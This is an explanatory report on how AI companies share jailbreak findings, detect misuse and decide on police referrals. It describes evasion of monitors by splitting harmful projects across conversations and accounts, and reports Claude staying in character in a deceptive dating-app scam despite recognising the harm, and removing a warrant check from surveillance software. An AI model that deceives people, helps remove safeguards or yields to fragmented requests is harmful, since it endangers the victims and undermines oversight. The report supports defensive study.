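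A software flaw needs a fix as well as a warning, so security researchers use a different procedure, called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in the image library before any attacker does. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has handled such reports since 1988. The coordinator alerts the companies whose programs include the library, and everyone agrees to keep the flaw secret for a limited time, often a few months, while they prepare updates. Then they publish the flaw and the fix together. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that under this arrangement no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. The approaching publication date also gives slow companies a reason to finish their updates.

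### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats to models, such as who is trying to break into them and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons

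The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all concerning safety or security, including safety research, detecting attacks, testing models and improving safeguards. A company that receives a list of jailbreaks can therefore train its own model to resist them, but it can't use the list to persuade customers that the model of the company that shared it is unsafe. The Forum also set up procedures to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may arrange among themselves.

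The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum said that sharing had made members' models safer and that it hoped to bring in other leading developers.

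Outsiders can't check how extensive or effective this sharing is, because the Forum has not published how many jailbreaks its members shared, who supplied them or how quickly the recipients responded. Confidentiality alone doesn't explain the lack of figures, since Lantern, the platforms' child-safety programme, publishes yearly counts for each type of signal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use the channel. The time between a report and a fix would be more informative than the number of reports, because a company could inflate the number by sending trivial ones.

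An earlier promise to share was also hard to verify. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to exchange information about risks with each other and with governments. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score across all eight commitments was 53%, and the Forum's six members had the six highest scores. But a company that shared a lot in private could score badly, and belonging to a forum for sharing probably earned points in itself.

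### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three Forum members were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who were extracting results from their models, a threat to the companies' own business. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) explains that this technique, called distillation, uses an existing "teacher" model to train a new "student" model. Providers that compare what they have seen may more easily spot a copier who spreads the work over several of them.

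If the report is right, fierce competitors can share information about suspicious use. But copying costs each company money, so each has a commercial reason to help catch the copiers. A company that tells a rival about a jailbreak helps the rival improve its product and may get nothing in return. Cooperation against copying is therefore only weak evidence that companies will share flaws as readily.

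### Amazon's report on Fable 5

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 began with a flaw report from Amazon, another Forum member and a major investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told administration officials about its jailbreak on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

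It is unclear whether Amazon had first raised the problem with Anthropic through the Forum. Anthropic still considers the finding minor, and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report.

Other developers have now seen a report of a flaw, serious or not, help take a competitor's best model off the market for almost three weeks. That might reasonably make a company more reluctant to tell its rivals about weaknesses in its own models. A less scrupulous company might see an advantage in reporting a rival's weakness directly to the government.

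The dispute was harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The draft scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
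- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

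If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's finding should also score 0 or close to it. That would be convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the dispute, though comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent. The comparison could also hide a shared problem. If five companies' models can all be tricked into giving the same dangerous help, each company can cite the other four to justify a low score for its own jailbreak.

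Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a shared rating system in November, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. With a common scale, a company receiving a rival's report would at least know what the rival means by "severe".

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

People outside the companies find many jailbreaks, and they often don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who file reports and people who receive them. Security researchers in this group tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

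The existing forms for reporting AI flaws differ greatly. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports. The forms also sort flaws and harms into different categories, so a researcher can't just copy answers from one form into another.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To warn all three companies, the researcher has to find three reporting channels, work out whether each accepts jailbreaks and describe the same problem three times. If the researcher warns only one company, the other two may never hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

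Longpre and colleagues based this finding on a review of forms and policies and on conversations with experts. They did not measure a rate. They did the work in the summer of 2025, only months after the Forum's agreement began, and their method could easily have missed reports that companies passed on confidentially. It gives a much better picture of the burden on researchers, because anyone can count the fields on a form.

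Longpre and colleagues' own reporting system lets a researcher fill in one form, with only six compulsory fields, and send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The system keeps no central store of reports, which gives attackers less to steal. It directs anyone reporting child-abuse imagery to the appropriate authorities. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

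A single form won't help researchers who have agreed to keep their findings confidential. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic reward people who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then warn another that has the same problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

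Companies can choose to lift the restriction on warning others. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like similar programmes for other dangers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that grades every jailbreak by the same standard, alerts all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and publishes how long each company takes to respond.

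### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix

This clearinghouse would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, but jailbreaks differ from ordinary software flaws at every step of coordinated disclosure.

| Step | Ordinary software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Goes to the maintainer, who can correct the code | May need to go to every developer with an affected model |
| Time to fix | One patch usually removes the flaw | Each developer adjusts its own safeguards, and a reworded jailbreak may get past them |
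| Publication | Tells users to install the patch | May teach attackers a method that still works elsewhere |

Software coordinators are used to notifying many companies about one flaw. A flaw in an image library, for example, can affect thousands of programs, but all of them need the same correction to the same function. AI developers use different models and filters, so each has to find its own defence. Research found dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The techniques were simple and already public. Companies with weaker safeguards may therefore have a lot to learn from those with stronger ones.

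A fix for a jailbreak can also make the product worse. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. By contrast, correcting the length check in the image library has almost no downside for legitimate users. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

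Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can learn from a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If they are right, companies would gain a lot from exchanging examples. No single patch would work for everyone, but each company could train its own filters on the shared examples.

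Publication is the hardest step to copy. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will continue to work. The evidence may also be dangerous, because the best proof that a model will help someone build a chemical weapon is the instructions it produced. A responsible researcher can't threaten to publish those instructions if the company does nothing, and so loses the leverage that researchers have over software companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

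### Warning defenders about a capability

Developers sometimes want a model to have a skill that is also dangerous. If a model is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, its developer can't remove this skill without making the model less useful to defenders. A proposal published in June 2024 would adapt coordinated disclosure to such cases. Developers, government testers and outside researchers would report evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would assess the reports and send the important ones to groups of agencies responsible for particular risks, so they could prepare before the capability became public.

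Suppose a company discovers before release that its new model can break into the control systems of power stations. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the energy authorities. The company and the authorities use the model to look for weaknesses in real power stations, and the operators fix any it finds. This would put Toner's "adaptation buffer" to use, because defenders would learn about the capability before attackers had it.

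Many experts consulted for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies that feared penalties might report almost everything, making the serious cases hard to find. Others might report too little because they weren't sure the law would protect them. The proposal also called for stronger reporting duties than those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

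Parts of the idea have since returned in other forms. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse, run by several federal agencies, for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic promised to participate when it brought Fable 5 back. It also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Under these commitments, one developer gives information to the government, but no one has to tell a rival that its model has the same weakness.

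### The planned AI-ISAC and legal protection

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology rather than an industry, and would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could not give a launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo". He also said the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to create a parallel group.

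The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since then, and others have started making their own plans. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an alliance linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the president's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

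IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information-technology industry, opposes creating a new body for AI threats. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, and the government could already send them what it knows. This argument is persuasive for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and banks, whose own ISACs understand their systems, but less so for jailbreaks, because the developers have to fix them and a hospital could do little with the details.

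Wherever companies share threats and flaws, they will want protection from antitrust claims and from penalties or lawsuits over the flaws they admit to. A federal council, CIPAC, used to give participants some protection. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it and, 15 months later, created a successor, ANCHOR-CI. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new council restores a formal channel for discussing threats but omits the liability protections. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal that would give AI companies access to more federal services and tools. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would not by itself restore the missing protections.

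Another protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The act allows companies to exchange signs of cyber threats and limits their liability when they do. In November the president's task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new protection.

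Renewing the law would help with only some of what AI developers need to share. The law covers information exchanged for cybersecurity purposes, such as the address of a server that sends malicious files. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen might not qualify, so a cautious lawyer could advise against sending it to a competitor.

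## Trust-and-safety teams: finding misuse among ordinary use

A company can warn its rivals only about misuse it has found. Online platforms have trust-and-safety teams to find misuse, and AI companies have set up their own. These teams depend on discernment, the ability to see misuse and tell it from ordinary use, and an AI company has much less information to judge from than a social network does.

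### From a post to an appeal

Suppose someone writes a post urging people to set fire to a local politician's house. The platform's team has already written a rule against incitement, with examples of what counts. Software scores the post when it appears, and users report it. If the score is high enough, the software removes the post at once. Otherwise the post goes into a queue, and a reviewer reads it together with the replies and the account's earlier posts. The reviewer may delete the post, limit how many people see it or suspend the account. If the author appeals, a second reviewer looks at the post and may restore it.

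Reports and appeals also help the team find its mistakes. Users report posts the software missed, and successful appeals identify posts it should have left alone. Carozza and Nossel think the big platforms' automated systems have become more accurate. They add that European rules require companies to reveal which posts they remove and why, so outsiders can look for mistakes too.

An AI company can write rules, queue suspicious cases and hear appeals in much the same way. But no bystander reports a private conversation, and victims rarely do either, because the harm happens somewhere else. A woman who loses her savings to a scammer may complain to her bank, but she has no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote his messages. The company therefore gets few of the complaints that would show what misuse its software misses.

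An AI company can refuse a request before the user has anything to misuse, because its own product writes the answer. A platform often acts after people have seen the post. But when the AI company misses a case of misuse, it has supplied the help itself.

Anthropic partly makes up for the missing complaints with outside tips. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators start with leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Then they ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve safeguards and, when relevant, tell governments, other investigators or the public.

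### One right flag in a thousand

Rare misuse is hard to pick out even with very accurate software. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 planners but also flags about 1 million other people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

Now suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation. They recognise 90% of the planners and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent users.

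| Stage | Planners | Innocent users | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | |
| After the detector | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 891 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 12 |

A flag upheld on review is about 80 times more likely to be right than one that hasn't been reviewed, but eleven out of twelve people still flagged are innocent. Review also raises the number of planners missed from 10 to 109. If each review takes ten minutes, a single pass requires about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 80 people. If the company ran the detector every month and it flagged different innocent people each time, about 12 million of them would come under suspicion in a year.

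Reviewers can improve the odds this much only if they have information the detector lacked. Suppose it flagged a novelist for asking how a character might poison a rival. A reviewer who reads only that request may be no better able to judge it. Earlier conversations containing chapters of the novel would probably settle the question, but the reviewer would have to read them. Investigators can still use a list of mostly innocent users to decide where to look next, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically and a worse one for calling the police.

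Flags are much more likely to be correct when the misuse is common. If one user in a thousand ran scams, the same detector would flag 990,000 scammers and about 999,000 innocent people, so about half its flags would be correct before any human review. The same software may therefore distinguish misuse from ordinary use reasonably well for fraud but fail to do so for mass violence.

Published tests of detectors use much higher false-alarm rates than this example does. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and writes text. They set the classifier to flag at most 5% of a sample of harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful excerpts in a test, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read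 the text. The classifier slowed the service by only 0.6% in one test, so a company could run it on all traffic.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is 50 times the rate in the example, and would produce 50 million false alarms among a billion innocent users. Researchers need some fixed rate to compare detectors fairly, and a company could choose a much lower one. But its detector would then miss more attacks, and the headline figure of 93.1% doesn't show how many more.

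### Three cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It divides the cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation by competitors.

In the largest fraud case, an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them. The apps claimed that every match was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep messaging. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play request, and no single chat revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the chats that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but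 stayed in character.

In the second case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform. Mali's state intelligence service wanted the platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component wrote a dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had Claude remove the component's warrant check. Much of the work was presumably ordinary database programming, which phone companies need too. Anthropic's ban on the subscriber ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the finished platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with a local model.

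In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application to find and engineer mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

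Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm, and it often didn't need to judge intent. Its reason for banning two researchers who were redesigning toxins was that they had used Claude from unsupported countries. It also says that general measures against networks of fake accounts often catch accounts like the dating studio's. Rules about location and false identities are much easier to enforce than rules about intentions. But they catch honest foreign scientists along with dishonest ones, and they don't help against a user who misuses the model from a supported country under her real name.

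Even people who misuse a model mostly use it for other things. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were designing a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. When the company searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields, and that the most advanced biological help should go only to vetted customers.

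### What a company chooses to publish

Anthropic acknowledges that its cases are notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse". A case also appears only if somebody misuses Anthropic's model, the company notices, and its investigators find time to pursue it. Careless offenders are more likely to be included as a result. In one case, Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for.

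Except for one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The models' safeguards may have kept offenders away, or offenders who used these models may have hidden better. Case studies can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only offenders who were detected.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users stood out from the rest by how they organised the model's work, and no longer by their technical skill. A sample this large is better evidence of what caught offenders have in common than a handful of chosen stories, but it still includes only people who were caught.

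OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often, and those from 2026 mostly concern scams and influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Some of the workers identified themselves, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI estimated, mainly from what the scammers typed, that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It warned that it could not verify their claims, and scammers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate.

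Influence operations are easier to check because they leave public traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a think tank in Israel. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts, which on their own looked like advertising. The evidence of deception was on the institute's website, where OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined were copies of work published elsewhere. Fortune (2026) then contacted a listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. Journalists could not check Anthropic's virology case this way because the company withheld the names of the laboratories and countries to protect the scientists.

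Sometimes people contribute to misuse without knowing it. In October, OpenAI reported on a fake research centre that Russians ran in Latin America. The centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). If one of them had asked a chatbot for help with her research, a trust-and-safety team that read her intentions perfectly would still have cleared her.

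The companies also have a commercial interest in some of the cases they publicise. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, a complaint that threatens OpenAI's own building plans. Both companies have published cases of distillation, which costs them business. Because of these interests, the mix of published cases may not show which misuse is most common or most harmful, though this is no reason to disbelieve the findings themselves.

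### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

A person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several conversations, accounts or companies. Anthropic's investigators saw this repeatedly. A Russian buyer who was obtaining goods for military customers despite European trade controls made requests for price quotes and tender documents that each seemed mundane. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent once the developer broke the work into smaller tasks.

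Monitors can recognise many harmful projects that have been split into pieces, when all the pieces are in one conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. The better versions scored a harmful split project higher than a harmless task about 95% of the time.

The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as useful only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the user's goal. In one transcript, the agent agrees to send a deceptive email at message 25 and hands over stolen data at message 68. A warning at message 1 would have interrupted work that still looked innocent, and one at message 71 would have come after the theft. All the monitors often missed this window on divided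 projects. After a late warning, the company can still close the account but can't undo the theft.

These results are probably optimistic. Another model wrote the agents' side of the transcripts and simulated their tools. Pramod and colleagues point out that real attackers can use more inventive methods than those in a benchmark. They also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a hundred times the rate in the illustrative example.

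Detection is much harder when the pieces of an attack are spread over several accounts, because a standard monitor examines one conversation at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this with difficult hacking exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every divided attack that stayed in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

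Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group has enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. This caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring did, with almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks because, although each dangerous answer may be new, attackers reused variations of the same trick in different accounts.

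The advantage shrank as Brown and colleagues added more harmless traffic. They mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the ratio is probably far higher on a popular chatbot. With more innocent users, more innocent requests happen to resemble an attacker's, so the base-rate problem arises again for groups.

Providers can pool only the evidence they receive. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In February, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without it only because the user later returned with status reports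 to edit. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found about the dating studio only after its own investigation, by which time thousands of people had been talking to invented partners.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring means that software, and sometimes a stranger, reads what people tell a chatbot in private. In the illustrative example, reviewers read the conversations of about a million innocent people to find 891 who were planning violence. Some of those conversations would concern illnesses, marriages or legal trouble. The people affected may not be customers. Users of the fake dating apps told characters they thought were human about serious illness and acute distress, and they could hardly have agreed to let Anthropic's investigators see those messages.

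The misuse that is hardest to detect is also the most intrusive to look for, because companies have to keep more data about their users. A detector like Alfano and colleagues' works during the conversation, so a company could use it without storing anything about users it doesn't flag. Brown and colleagues' monitor has to store earlier requests and compare them with other users' work. Tracking users from one company to another would reveal still more about them. GIFCT's working group considers such tracking critical to understanding terrorist use of AI, but acknowledges that privacy complicates it.

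Some business customers pay for zero data retention, a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The platform the virologists used relied on such a service to hide its content, and after Anthropic's bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered the same protection. Anthropic now argues that companies can offer advanced biological help safely only if they keep some data and check who their customers are.

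This argument works well for a narrow set of dangerous capabilities. A virologist who wants expert help with engineered viruses can reasonably accept closer scrutiny, as she does when she works in a high-security laboratory. The argument is much weaker for keeping everyone's conversations, because reviewers would have more innocent people to flag by mistake and would understand those conversations less well than the work of a small group of specialists.

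Stored conversations can also be used in ways users never expected. Anthropic says AI providers will continue to learn things about threats that even governments don't know, partly because researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to its models, and it sees this as an opportunity for early warning. But providers' investigators would also be able to see an honest scientist's unpublished results, and a government that learned what a provider could see might demand access for reasons unrelated to weapons.

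The safety gains to weigh against these costs vary greatly. Closing the dating studio's accounts cut off a fraud that was reaching thousands of people, and the evidence came largely from patterns in the accounts, which reveal less than the conversations do. The gains were smaller in Mali, where the surveillance platform survived, and against the virologists' platform, which soon returned. Anyone who can run a good open-weight model privately can avoid this monitoring altogether. It therefore makes sense to start with the least intrusive evidence, such as clusters of fake accounts, and to let a person read conversations only when that evidence points to serious harm.

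Case studies of offenders can't show how many innocent customers' conversations reviewers also read. A company could publish that number, and the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, without telling attackers how its detectors work.

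## When an AI company should tell the police

A company that discovers a dangerous user can close the account, but it needs the police to visit the user's home, question the family or take away a gun. The action condition, which requires a warning to reach someone able to act on it, therefore often depends on whether the company calls them. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, from ChatGPT over violent content but did not call the police. Eight months later she carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

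### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister just over two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to report her. The company decided that she had broken the rules but did not report her because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

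On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI gave the second account to the police.

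The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty people who had been at the school sued on 2 September, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the company for walking away from mediation. On 21 September the province and the local school board filed their own suit to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care and a new school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that the eight claims in this suit have the same headings, in the same order, as the first eight in one family's suit. The overlap shows that the lawyers share a legal theory but doesn't show that the evidence is strong.

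No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' account of what happened inside OpenAI. The company disputes much of it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the threat? | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | It saw no credible and imminent planning |
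| Who decided? | Executives responsible for public relations overruled the investigators, and Altman approved | Its head of global affairs was not involved, and public relations played no part |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violence | It did not know about the account until after the shooting |

The two sides agree on more than the table shows. The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police, and Altman has apologised to the town for not doing so. They mostly dispute who recommended what and why the company did not alert the police. According to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), the families allege that a report would have exposed how much violent conversation takes place on ChatGPT.

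OpenAI has not yet answered these claims in court. It asked the California court to dismiss the suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts are better placed to judge questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families' lawyers told CP24 (2026) that the estates of the murdered children could not claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia.

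More evidence is due to be released. The province says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history, and the company is challenging an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). But on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that most of the conversations be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

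The conversations should show what she wrote and how ChatGPT replied, but they won't show what the reviewers recommended or whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. OpenAI declined to answer when a journalist asked whether they had, according to the journalist's interview in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Anyone who reads the logs now also knows what happened later, which could bias their judgment of the June 2025 decision. A fairer test would mix her first account with a few hundred others that OpenAI banned for violent content, remove the names, and ask threat-assessment specialists which ones they would have reported.

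### From planning to risk

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria when it wrote to the minister in February. It had consulted mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts some months earlier, and had decided that a user could be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. On 28 April it published the new standard in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), in which it promises to notify the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

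Suppose a user writes for weeks about hating his former classmates, mentions that he has obtained a gun, and asks for help with a farewell letter. He never names a school or a date, so a reviewer looking for a plan might not have found one. Under the new criteria, the reviewer can treat the pattern as a warning sign and pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk using a structured set of questions. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

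O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", since the attack was still eight months away. The company may now read the word loosely, or it may think some of what the user wrote suggested an earlier attack. OpenAI has not published the structured questions, so nobody outside the company can work out which other accounts it would report.

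Parents, as well as the police, can act on a warning. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account over violence. A parent can remove a gun or find a doctor without anyone opening a police file. But this works only for families who have linked their accounts, and a parent may be one of the people in danger.

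### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little more than two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries' authorities received the referrals or how many led to arrests.

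Without an earlier figure, researchers can't tell from this number how much the new criteria changed. If OpenAI made 180 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, the change was slight, but if it made 10, the change was large. Researchers also can't tell from the number whether the threshold is in the right place. They would need to know how many of the 200 people were dangerous, and how many of those whom reviewers considered but did not report went on to hurt someone.

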